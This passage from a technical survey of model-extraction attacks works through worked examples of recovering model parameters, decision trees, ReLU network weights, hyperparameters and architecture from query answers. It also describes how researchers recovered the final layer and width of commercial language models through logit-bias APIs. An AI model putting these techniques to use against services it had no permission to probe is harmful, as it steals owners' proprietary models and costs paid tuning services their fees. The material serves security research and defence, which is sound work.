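$$T_i(x_i) = \text{ReLU}(x_i - a_i) + \text{ReLU}(x_i - b_i) - 2\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(x_i - \tfrac{a_i + b_i}{2}\right)$$

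This is zero outside the interval from $a_i$ to $b_i$ and peaks in the middle. The network adds up $k$ such bumps, each scaled to a height of 1, subtracts $k-1$ and applies one more ReLU. The output is zero unless all $k$ features fall inside their intervals at once. (The paper divides each bump by $b_i - a_i$, which gives a height of only ½ and a network that outputs zero everywhere once $k$ is 2 or more. Doubling the scale fixes this, and the theorem survives.)

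Suppose each feature can take $p$ values. The non-zero output could then be hidden in any of $p^k$ separate boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out at most one of them. In the worst case, the attacker needs about $p^k$ queries. An ordinary image has $p = 256$ values per pixel, so three pixels and nine units in the first layer require nearly 17 million queries. Ten pixels and 30 units require about $10^{24}$.

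The theorem is a problem only for an attacker who needs functional equivalence. A substitute that always outputs zero would agree with the hidden-box network on all but one in $p^k$ inputs, so its fidelity would be almost perfect on most distributions. The theorem also concerns networks built to be hard to extract, and an attack can avoid the worst case by making assumptions about the target.

An attacker who has extracted a functionally equivalent model might be unable to confirm it. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. One network always outputs zero. The other takes a 1 for each number to include and a 0 for each number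 to leave out, and its output is nonzero only if the included numbers add up to the total. If the list is 3, 5, 9 and the total is 14, including 5 and 9 produces a nonzero output. If the total is 10, no choice does, so the two networks are equivalent. Checking equivalence therefore means solving the subset-sum problem. Fidelity is much easier to check, because the attacker can estimate it from a sample of inputs.

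Jagielski and colleagues give a separate hardness result for fidelity, taken from work by Das and colleagues on deep networks with random weights. It applies to learning methods that use only noisy averages over the data, among which they include gradient descent, the standard way to train a network. For these methods, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the network's depth. Real target models have been trained and are presumably more regular than random ones, so the result is a weak guide to how well attacks on them will work.

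### How randomness in training limits fidelity

For trained models, the best evidence comes from the clothing-picture experiment by Jagielski and colleagues. Models from repeated training runs agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of adversarial examples made with the target. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the training examples barely raised agreement on ordinary images, but raised it to 73.6% on the adversarial examples and from 60.2% to 65.7% on uniform noise. Chance therefore affects agreement most on inputs unlike the ordinary images, which is a problem for an attacker who wants to make adversarial examples.

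The disagreements on ordinary images were concentrated among the less typical ones. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images by several measures of typicality. By the two measures that best predicted agreement, nearly all of their 90 trained models classified roughly the most typical half in the same way. Substitutes tend to go wrong on the unusual images that a study of the target's mistakes, or of outliers in its training data, would depend on.

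The experiment may not establish 93.4% as a strict limit on fidelity, because Jagielski and colleagues describe the figure both as agreement among the copies and as fidelity to the target. If it measures agreement among copies, the strict limit is 96.7%, because two copies that disagree on 6.6% of inputs cannot both match the target on those inputs. Even then, 93.4% is a fair estimate if the target behaves like one more copy from the same training process.

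Both limits apply only to attackers who train a substitute. Jagielski and colleagues calculated the weights of small digit classifiers directly, and the copies made the same predictions as the targets on all 10,000 test images.

### Attacks that are hard to classify

The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues classifies an attack's behavioural goals by the measures its paper reports, so one attack can have two goals. The Black-box Dissector, for example, trains a substitute from hard labels and estimates the missing confidence scores by erasing parts of each image. The paper reports 80.47% accuracy, 82.14% fidelity and 76.63% transferability, and the survey lists the attack under both equal effectiveness and consistent predictions.

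This rule is easy to apply, but it makes an attack's goal depend on how thorough the researchers were. In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues recommended that everyone report both accuracy and fidelity. If researchers followed this advice, every new attack would be classified as having both goals, and the distinction would no longer separate one attack from another. Their paper instead groups comparable attacks by the attacker's knowledge and uses the goals only to decide what to measure.

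It would be better to infer the goal from the design of the attack where possible. Hu and Pang, whose work the 2023 survey describes, copied image generators in two ways, depending on the goal. For high fidelity, they trained a substitute on the images that the target produced. For high accuracy, they trained it on only the best of those images, which they selected using the part of the target that judges image quality. For many attacks on classifiers, the goal can't be inferred this way, because an attacker can train the same substitute with the same loss for either purpose.

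Aarts and colleagues, also covered in that survey, proposed an attack whose goal the scheme does not describe well. The attacker trains a substitute only to a certain standard and sells its predictions. When the substitute's confidence is low, the attacker buys a prediction from the target and passes it on. The combined service can be profitable even if the substitute is much worse than the target, provided the substitute's confidence is low on the inputs it would get wrong. Measuring the accuracy or fidelity of the substitute alone would understate the threat.

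The goal that researchers claim can also differ from what they achieve. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, set out to steal the weights of image classifiers whose architecture the attacker knows. They sent each target 600,000 random black-and-white images, recorded the probabilities it returned and trained a new network on them. The accuracies on four datasets support the 2023 survey's decision to count this as behaviour stealing:

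| Images the target classifies | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.03% | 95.93% |
| Classical Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 94.79% | 81.18% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 92.16% | 75.31% |
| Letters (notMNIST) | 88.62% | 10.47% |

If the attack had recovered the weights, even in a rescaled or reordered form, each substitute would have been exactly as accurate as its target. None was, and the substitute for letters was about as accurate as guessing among ten classes. Roberts and colleagues did not compare the two sets of weights. They also write of "functionally" replicating the weights, which is closer to a claim about behaviour. The survey's rule puts the attack under equal effectiveness, which fits its aim fairly well but its result on letters very badly.

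An attack that actually recovers weights can also fall short of its aim. Jagielski and colleagues call their direct attack functionally equivalent, and for networks of up to 50,000 parameters the copies made the same predictions as their targets on all the test digits. At 100,000 parameters, the copies disagreed with their targets on about 2 of the 10,000 digits. In the worst case, a copy of a network with 128 hidden units agreed with its target only 80% of the time, because a few wrong weights had caused errors in the calculations that followed. A further round of training raised agreement to 99.75%.

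## Recovering a model's parameters from its answers

An attacker who knows what kind of formula a model uses can sometimes calculate the model's parameters from its answers, without training a substitute. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues describe four types of these attacks: equation-solving, witness-finding, path-finding and the recovery of ReLU networks. Each type relies on the mathematics of one kind of model, so an attack that can copy a decision tree exactly does not work on a neural network.

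### Solving equations

Logistic regression is the simplest case. The model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a bias $\beta$ and turns the total into the probability of one of two classes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}} \qquad\text{or, rearranged,}\qquad \ln\frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The attacker can compute the left side of the second equation, called the log-odds, from the confidence score. The right side is linear in the unknown weights and bias, so each query gives one linear equation. There are $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ queries are enough if the equations are linearly independent.

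Suppose that a model with two inputs returns 0.269 at (0, 0), 0.731 at (1, 0) and 0.5 at (0, 1).

- At (0, 0), the log-odds are $\ln(0.269/0.731) = -1$. Both inputs are zero, so the bias is −1.
- At (1, 0), the log-odds are 1. The first weight plus the bias equals 1, so the first weight is 2.
- At (0, 1), the log-odds are 0, so the second weight is 1.

The attacker can now predict the model's output for any input without paying for a query. For example, the model would return 0.881 at (1, 1).

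Tramèr and colleagues tried this attack on logistic regressions they had trained on several two-class datasets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with their targets on every input tested, and their confidence scores differed by less than one part in a billion. The attacker needs to know the type of model and how the service prepares its inputs, but doesn't need realistic data. The number of queries depends on the number of input features and not on the size of the training set, so training on more data gives no extra protection.

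With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, because the softmax function divides by a sum over all the classes. Tramèr and colleagues solved them numerically, adjusting the copy's parameters until its probabilities matched the recorded ones. For a five-class model with 530 parameters, 265 queries produced a copy that matched the target on 99.96% of test inputs, and 530 queries raised this to 100%. Fewer queries than parameters can suffice because each answer contains five probabilities.

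They used the same approach on a neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters. The numerical search can end at a solution that fits the recorded answers fairly well but is not the target model. With one query per parameter, the copy agreed with the target model on 98.68% of test inputs, and with five it agreed on 99.96%. The 2023 survey says equation-solving takes 1 to 4 queries per parameter. One is right for logistic regression, but four is slightly too low for networks, since the best result in that experiment took five and was still not exact.

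It is also debatable whether the attack on the network belongs in this family. The attacker sends random inputs, assumes a known architecture and fits a new network to the answers by gradient descent. Roberts and colleagues did much the same with their noise images, and the survey classified their attack as substitute training. Equation-solving is a distinct method only when the equations have a single solution that the attacker can reliably find, as they do for logistic regression. (Wang and Gong applied it to a training setting, the regularisation constant, in models whose parameters they already knew.)

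An attack can do damage even if it doesn't fully solve for the model's parameters. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model with 412,160 parameters using 41,216 queries, or one query for every ten parameters. The copy's probabilities were off by only about 0.001. From the copy, they reconstructed recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training set, using about 20 times fewer queries than reconstructing them directly from the target would have taken.

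### Finding the boundary from labels alone

If the two-input model returned only labels, the attacker could not calculate the log-odds. Lowd and Meek had already solved this problem in 2005 for linear classifiers, which include two-class logistic regression. Their attack starts with one input from each class and changes one input's features one at a time until its label flips. This gives a pair of "sign witnesses", two inputs that differ in a single feature but belong to different classes.

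In the example above, (0, 0) is in the negative class and (1, 0) is in the positive class, so these points are already sign witnesses for the first feature. The label becomes positive as that feature rises, so its weight is positive, and the attacker sets the weight to 1. The attacker then searches for the value of the first feature at which the label flips, which is 0.5. Starting again from (0, 0) and raising the second feature, the attacker finds that the label flips at 1. A full unit of the second feature therefore has the same effect as half a unit of the first, so the second weight is 0.5 and the bias is −0.5.

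These values are half the true ones. They give the right label for every input, but the attacker doesn't learn the overall scale and so can't reproduce the confidence scores. Using labels is also slow, because each one can only halve the interval that contains the point where the label changes. Ten queries locate that point to about a thousandth of the starting range.

Oliynyk and colleagues say that Lowd and Meek's attack takes at least 11 queries per parameter, although their table lists 5 to 25 for Lowd and Meek's own experiments. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to run the attack on their logistic regressions, 50 times as many as equation-solving. Training a substitute took fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's attack if the attacker could accept small errors. With an average of 827 queries, chosen near the substitute's own boundary, the substitute matched the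 target on over 99% of inputs.

The attack doesn't work with more than two classes. It also fails when the service converts the inputs before passing them to the model, for example by turning a category into a row of zeros and ones, because the attacker can no longer change one feature smoothly. Substitute training worked about equally well in that case.

### Tracing the paths of a decision tree

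A decision tree gives the same answer for every input that reaches the same leaf, so there is no smooth formula to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used that answer, usually a label and a confidence score, to identify the leaf. Suppose a loan model returns "approve" with a score of 0.83 for an applicant with an income of 50. The attacker varies only the income and finds that the answer changes at 40 and at 60. The path to this leaf must therefore require an income above 40 and at most 60.

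The attacker repeats this for every feature, then sends inputs just outside the limits to reach new leaves. The search ends when there are no new leaves to explore. If two leaves have the same label and score, the attacker may mistake them for one leaf and miss the condition that separates them. This mistake is less likely with regression trees, which predict a number such as a price, because two leaves are unlikely to share the same number.

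Some services also accepted inputs with features left blank, and answered from the point in the tree where the missing feature was needed. The attacker could then start with every feature blank and uncover the tree from the top. Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on eight trees that users of BigML, a machine-learning service, had made public. For the largest, with 318 leaves, allowing blanks reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609, and both versions copied the tree perfectly.

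The text of the 2023 survey gives 66 to 317 queries per leaf for the version without blanks, but its table gives 19 to 318 for classification trees. The figure of 19 comes from a tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers. The attack used few queries because it missed most of the leaves, and the copy agreed with the target on only 86.40% of random inputs. With blanks allowed, the attack copied that tree perfectly using about 21 queries per leaf.

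### Finding where the units switch on

A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear: its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves, until some unit's weighted total crosses zero and the unit switches on or off. A critical point is an input at which a unit's total is exactly zero. In 2019, Milli and colleagues showed how to recover a network with one hidden layer from its critical points, assuming that each answer included the rate of change (the gradient). Jagielski and colleagues made the attack work with ordinary outputs by comparing the answers to two nearby inputs.

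The attacker first queries the model at points along a random straight line through the space of inputs. A graph of the output along this line consists of straight segments, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. If a stretch of the line contains only one kink, the attacker can measure the slope at each end, extend the two segments and calculate where they meet. The attacker then checks the result with one more query. This method takes a fixed number of queries, whereas repeatedly halving the stretch takes more for every extra digit of precision.

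Each kink then gives the weights of one unit. Suppose the unit contributes $3\,\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ to the output, and the attacker has found the critical point (1, 1). The slope of the output changes by 6 when they move through this point in the direction of $x_1$ and by 3 in the direction of $x_2$, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. If both inputs rise together, the slope changes by 3. It would change by 9 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs. All the other units stay on or stay off at this point, so they contribute the same amount to the slope on either side of it and don't affect the change.

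The attacker now knows that the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The scale doesn't matter, since rescaling a unit leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, and the bias follows from the fact that the total at (1, 1) is zero. But the attacker can't yet tell $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ from its mirror image, $-2x_1 + x_2 + 1$. For any total $z$,

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = z + \text{ReLU}(-z)$$

so the unit and its mirror image differ only by a straight-line function and produce identical kinks. To settle the sign, the attacker finds one input that raises this unit's total slightly above zero and another that lowers it, without changing the totals of the other units. Only the input that switches the unit on changes the network's output. Such inputs exist if the network has at least as many inputs as hidden units and its weights are independent. Once the hidden layer is known, the output layer is a set of linear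 equations.

Networks with several hidden layers are much harder to recover, because a kink can come from any layer and the attacker can't set the inputs of deeper units directly. Rolnick and Kording showed in theory how to recover networks of any depth, but in practice recovered only the first two layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, went further by treating the problem like an attack on a cipher, with the weights as the secret key. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) described this as the only attack so far shown to be practical beyond two layers.

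Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov first run the one-layer calculation at every critical point. Points from the same first-layer unit give the same weights, up to scale, while points from deeper layers give results that look random. The attacker keeps the repeated results, treats the first layer as known and moves on to the next. In deeper layers, about half the units feeding into a given unit are off at any one time, which hides the weights on those connections. The attacker therefore combines partial results from several critical points of the same unit.

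Small errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer becomes $10^{-4}$ in the second and can prevent recovery of the third, so the attack adds a step to refine each layer before recovering the next.

### What the recovery of ReLU networks costs

| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 12,500 | 151,000 | 12 |
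| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | 12 |
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 |
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 |
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 2 | 210 | 65,500 | 312 |
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 3 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 |
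| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 2 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |

The 2023 survey reports a drop from 312 to about 12 queries per parameter for larger networks, but this combines results from two different attacks on networks of different depth. Among the deeper networks, the number of queries per parameter does fall with size, from 312 to 92. With one hidden layer, the attack by Jagielski and colleagues uses 12 queries per parameter at every size they tested, which makes sense because each weight needs its own slope measurements.

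The later attack costs at least twice as much on one-layer networks, but it is far more precise. On the network with 25,120 parameters, the largest error in any weight was about 0.3 with the earlier attack and less than one billionth with the later one. To measure success, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov relax functional equivalence slightly. Two models are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

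$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

A $\delta$ of zero means the outputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The extraction of the network with 4,020 parameters met this standard with an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-12}$. Rolnick and Kording's method took about 4.2 million queries on the network with 210 parameters, or 20,000 per parameter. It failed in all ten attempts on a slightly larger network.

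### Why exact recovery stays small

The 2020 attack needed few queries to find the signs of the units, but it could take too much computing time. In general it had to try the possible combinations of signs, and a layer of 256 units has $2^{256}$ of them. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced techniques that avoid this search. They took only 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a classifier of small colour photographs with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters.

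The remaining obstacles have more to do with what the attacker sees. The 2020 attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any input, and receives raw outputs calculated with 64-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about 16 decimal digits. The attacker needs most of those digits to calculate a slope from the tiny difference between two nearly equal outputs. Many deployed models use 16-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about three digits, and at that precision the two outputs would often be identical.

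*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this as one reason the polynomial-time attacks don't apply to the convolutional image models it studies. Those models are also larger, and some of their layers have more units than inputs, which makes it harder to control the units one at a time. Attackers with physical access to the chip can avoid some of these limits by reading parameters from its power use.

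Even if precision were no problem, exact recovery of the model that Knockoff Nets copied would take about 250 million queries, at 12 per parameter. Training a good substitute took only 60,000. An attacker would have reason to make the extra queries only if they needed the target's exact behaviour.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists five reasons why the ReLU attacks don't carry over to language models. These models take words instead of numbers as input, so there are no nearby inputs to compare. They also use smoother functions than ReLU, contain components that the attacks can't handle, are much larger, and return outputs of limited precision.

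### One layer of a language model

Carlini and Paleka's team found a way to recover part of such a model by starting from the output instead of the input. A language model gives a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, according to how likely that token is to come next. It computes these logits by multiplying a list of $h$ internal numbers, $g(p)$, by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each of the $l$ tokens:

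$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt. The vocabulary size $l$ is much larger than the length $h$ of the internal list. In one version of Meta's LLaMA model, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is 4,096, so every list of logits the model can produce lies in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 32,000-dimensional space. Similarly, if a model had two internal numbers and three tokens, all its answers would lie on a plane in three-dimensional space.

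The attacker collects the logits for more than $h$ random prompts, where $h$ is the width of the model, and puts them in a table $Q$ with one column per prompt. The number of independent columns is $h$. Because of rounding, the columns never depend on each other exactly, so the attacker calculates the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they suddenly drop. For a model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The one apparent miss was a small version of GPT-2 with a width of 768, for which the attack reported 757, the number of dimensions the model was actually using.

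The same calculation gives the layer itself, except for an unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$:

$$Q = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad U\Sigma = W G$$

Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Rotating the internal numbers and adjusting $W$ to compensate leaves every answer unchanged, so no set of queries can reveal the rotation. To test the attack on open models, Carlini and colleagues chose the $G$ that gave the best fit to the real weights. The remaining error was at most $6 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $2 \times 10^{-2}$ for a model with random weights.

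Commercial services did not return full lists of logits, but some returned scores for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this to reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars, and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under 200 dollars and estimated that recovering its full last layer would cost under 2,000 dollars. They deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive.

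The attack recovers only the last layer, which in the LLaMA model mentioned above has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total, and can't answer prompts by itself. The 2023 survey's rule that stolen parameters bring identical behaviour therefore doesn't hold here. In practice, the attack is mainly useful for finding the model's width, which is a clue to its overall size.

The attack also shows that longer answers greatly reduce the number of queries needed per parameter. An attacker who could see all the logits would need about one query for every 32,000 weights in the layer, because each answer contains 32,000 numbers. This is far fewer queries per weight than for logistic regression.

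### Recovery from hard labels

An attacker cannot measure slopes in a ReLU network that returns only a label, because the label stays constant until the input crosses a class boundary. But that boundary is made of flat pieces that join where a unit switches on or off. In principle, an attacker can find points on the boundary, work out the angle of each piece and calculate the weights from those angles, much as Lowd and Meek did for a boundary with only one piece.

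*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes its attack as the first functionally equivalent extraction of this kind. For a network with $n$ units, it shows that $n + 1$ particular combinations of active and inactive units reveal all the parameters. The experiments covered networks of up to 100,000 parameters and took at most several hours on a single processor core. However, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that the method suits only a limited range of models and that its running time grows exponentially. It also questions whether a later attack by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others runs in polynomial time, as they claimed.

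Work in 2026 has concentrated on removing the remaining assumptions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) tests its method on a small fully connected network and on LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for reading digits. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 units, the largest error in any parameter was about $2^{-44}$, so labels alone can be enough for very precise recovery. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses sign recovery, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) considers attackers who don't know the architecture.

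*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) targets a defence against these attacks. The attacker sorts the partial results by unit and keeps collecting critical points until no weights are missing. Like most of this literature, the paper concerns fully connected ReLU networks, which are far simpler than the models that companies sell access to.

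## Recovering hyper-parameters and architecture from queries

Most attacks that calculate a network's weights assume that the attacker already knows its architecture, and they don't reveal how the owner trained it. The architecture and training settings can be valuable in themselves because finding good ones takes a lot of computation. To choose the strength of regularisation, for example, an owner typically divides the training data into, say, five parts. For each candidate value, they train five times, each time testing on a different part and training on the other four. Seven candidates would take 35 training runs, whereas someone who already knew the best value would need only one.

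Some companies sell this search as a service. Oliynyk and colleagues' 2023 survey describes two ways to train a model with Amazon or Microsoft. The customer can let the service search for good settings, which it never discloses, or supply the settings and pay less. Wang and Gong's *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2018) showed that a customer could pay for the search on a small sample of their data, work out the secret setting, and then train on all the data at the lower price.

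### Solving for the penalty

Many training methods choose the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = L(w) + \lambda R(w)$$

Here $L$ measures the model's error on the training data, $R$ is a penalty on large weights, and the hyper-parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, a tiny change to any weight makes no difference to the total, so the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L(w) + \lambda \nabla R(w) = 0$$

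An attacker who has the weights and the training data, and who knows the training method, can calculate both gradients. Only $\lambda$ is unknown. There is one equation for each weight, and the equations may disagree slightly because training rarely reaches the exact minimum. Wang and Gong therefore take the value that fits them best. With $b = \nabla L(w)$ and $a = \nabla R(w)$, this is

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{a \cdot b}{a \cdot a}$$

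Ridge regression, which predicts a number and penalises the squares of the weights, gives a simple example. With one input and no bias, training minimises $\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda w^2$. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by 2 gives

$$\sum_i x_i (w x_i - y_i) + \lambda w = 0$$

Suppose the training data are the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the learned weight is 1. A weight of 2 would fit both points perfectly, so the penalty must have pulled the weight down. The model predicts 1 and 2, so its errors are −1 and −2. The equation becomes $1(-1) + 2(-2) + \lambda = 0$, so the penalty strength $\lambda$ is 5.

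Wang and Gong tested the attack on six datasets with penalties from 0.001 to 1,000. For the regression methods, the estimates were off by less than one part in 10,000. Ridge regression was among the easiest targets because a formula gives its weights exactly, while most other methods approach the minimum in steps and stop slightly short of it. Wang and Gong prove that the estimate is perfect at an exact minimum and that its error grows in proportion to small deviations from that minimum. This could make attacks on large neural networks less accurate, because their owners often stop training well before the minimum. The neural networks they tested had only three layers.

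### What the attack saved on Amazon

In a test on a real service, Wang and Gong trained logistic regressions on Amazon's platform, using half of a banking dataset with 45,210 records. The penalty came from SigOpt, a separate tuning service, rather than from Amazon. Amazon did not disclose the weights, so Wang and Gong first calculated them from the answers to 200 queries, using the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues, and then solved for the penalty.

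| Approach | Cost | Difference in accuracy from the full search |
|---|---|---|
| Search and train on all the training data | $1.02 | None |
| Search and train on 15% of it | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Search on 3%, steal the penalty, retrain on all of it | $0.16 | 0.92% |

The attack saved 86 cents, but the saving should grow with larger datasets, because the cost of the search rises faster than the amount of data. In a simulation with another type of classifier on the same dataset, the attack cut the computation by a factor of about 15 with almost no loss of accuracy. The victim is the tuning service, which loses most of its fee. The customer already owns the data and is entitled to use the model.

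As a defence, Wang and Gong tried rounding the weights before giving them to the customer. Rounding to one decimal place changed the models' performance by less than 2%. In the ridge example, the penalty is $10/w - 5$. If the true weight were 1.04, the penalty would be 4.62, but an attacker who saw only the rounded weight of 1.0 would calculate 5, about 8% too high.

Rounding worked less well for lasso, a method that penalises the absolute values of the weights. On one dataset, rounding to one decimal place multiplied the attacker's error by $10^{11}$ for ridge regression but only by 100 for lasso. The ridge calculation divides by the weights, which are often small, so a small change in them has a large effect, whereas the lasso calculation uses only their signs. Wang and Gong conclude that squared penalties are safer, but comparing growth rates exaggerates the difference. The error for ridge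 regression starts near zero, and an error of $10^{-13}$ could grow by a factor of $10^{11}$ and still be only 1%.

Customers could save money even with rounded weights. In a simulation that used 10% of the data for the search, the final model's accuracy was within about 0.1% of that from the full search, with a sixth of the computation. A small error in the penalty has little effect on accuracy, so the attacker doesn't need a precise estimate.

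The attack fails if the attacker doesn't know the training method. Wang and Gong point out that two methods with different penalties could produce identical weights, and then no calculation could tell them apart. The attack also recovers only penalty strengths, not settings such as the learning rate, which doesn't appear in the equation.

### White-box access with something left to steal

Oliynyk and colleagues use Wang and Gong's attack to illustrate what an attacker with white-box access can still steal. The attacker may know the architecture and every weight but not how the owner trained the model.

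The attack requires the training data as well as white-box access to the model. A ridge model with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 5 if it was trained on (1, 2) and (2, 4), but 0 if it was trained on (1, 1) and (2, 2), so an attacker who sees only the model can't find the penalty. Oliynyk and colleagues don't mention the training data when they describe what the attack requires. They give equation-solving as an example of an approach that needs no meaningful data, which is true of the attacks on parameters but not of this one.

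An attacker can start without white-box access. In the Amazon experiment, the attacker knew the type of model but not its weights (grey-box access) and obtained the weights with queries. The access labels don't cover the attacker's data, so it is hard to tell from them who can carry out this attack.

### Recognising settings from answers

There is no comparable equation for the number of layers or the batch size (the number of examples processed before each weight update). *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a classifier, called the meta-model, to predict such settings. The researchers trained thousands of networks with known settings, recorded each one's answers to a set of images, and trained the meta-model to predict the settings from those answers. To attack a target, they sent it the same images and gave its answers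 to the meta-model.

Oh and colleagues tested this on MNIST digit classifiers because each takes only about five minutes to train. Training 10,000 candidates took 40 GPU-days. They discarded those with less than 98% accuracy and combined some of the rest into ensembles, bringing the total to 11,282 models. They used 5,000 to train the meta-model and another 1,000 as targets.

The simplest version sends the target 100 ordinary images of digits and records the ten probabilities it returns for each. From these 1,000 numbers, the meta-model predicted 12 settings with an average accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 34.9% by chance. Another version uses a single specially made image. To detect max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of the image, Oh and colleagues adjusted the pixels until candidate models with max-pooling classified the image as a 1 and those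 without it classified it as a 0. The label returned by the target then showed whether it used max-pooling, with 94.8% accuracy. The best version combined the two methods, using a meta-model to interpret the outputs for 100 specially made images, and averaged 80.1%.

| Setting | Number of options | Chance | Best meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 2 | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Size of the image filters | 2 | 50.0% | 97.7% |
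| Part of the training data used | 7 | 14.3% | 95.6% |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 33.3% | 80.3% |
| Training algorithm | 3 | 33.3% | 79.3% |
| Batch size | 3 | 33.3% | 54.3% |
| Number of parameters | 8 | 12.5% | 45.2% |

The 80.1% is an average accuracy across individual settings, so the attacker may get the whole description right much less often. Two of the 12 settings follow from the others. If mistakes on the remaining ten were independent, the meta-model would get all ten right only about 13% of the time.

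The results also depend on what the target returns. With ordinary images and only the top label, average accuracy fell to 39.5%, barely above chance, because good digit classifiers nearly always give the same label. When the target returned a ranking of all ten digits, accuracy was 69.7%. Returning only the least likely digit gave 54.4%, though few services would have a reason to do this. An attacker who sees only the top label does better with specially made images, averaging 52.7% with one image per setting, but these images look nothing like digits, so the owner may notice them.

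### Why the candidates matter

The meta-model can output only values from a fixed list. If every candidate network has two, three or four convolutional layers, it will predict one of those numbers even when the target has seven. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the setting must also noticeably affect the target's outputs, and that the attacker must be sure the target is the same general kind of network as the candidates.

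Oh and colleagues tested what happens when the target falls outside the candidates' range. They trained a meta-model on networks with two or three layers of each main type and used it on networks with four. It kept 80.7% of its advantage over chance on the settings other than the numbers of layers, which they left out of the score because the meta-model had no examples of the right answer. The test therefore shows that the meta-model can still predict an unfamiliar target's other settings better than chance, but not whether it can identify a setting it has never seen.

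The candidates were also trained on the same digit dataset as the targets. *DREAM* (2023) points out that attackers usually can't get a target's training data, and proposes a meta-model that works without it. *DREAM* (2024), a later paper with the same short title, describes a generator that turns the outputs of models trained on different kinds of images into features that don't depend on the kind of image. The meta-model then predicts the target's settings from those features. The attacker still has to train the candidates.

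Training thousands of large image classifiers would take far too much computation, so Oh and colleagues used 19 ready-made ones from five families of architecture. With 100 queries, the meta-model predicted the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They then used networks from the predicted family to make adversarial examples, which the target misclassified 85.7% of the time. It misclassified examples made with a mixture of families 82.2% of the time, so knowing the architecture helped by only 3.5 percentage points on a test with 100 images.

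Oliynyk and colleagues call the meta-model the "first and so far only" query-based attack that reveals architecture, but their own table also lists Rolnick and Kording's attack on ReLU networks as revealing it. The table is right, because recovering a network unit by unit reveals how many units each layer has. Rolnick and Kording's attack isn't limited to a list of candidate architectures, but it works only on ReLU networks.

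### The size of a language model

Many developers of commercial language models keep the models' size secret. Carlini and colleagues found a model's width by using a control over logits that major providers have since removed or restricted. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack, NightVision, that doesn't need this control. The attacker sees only the log-probability of each token the model produces and the time the model takes to answer.

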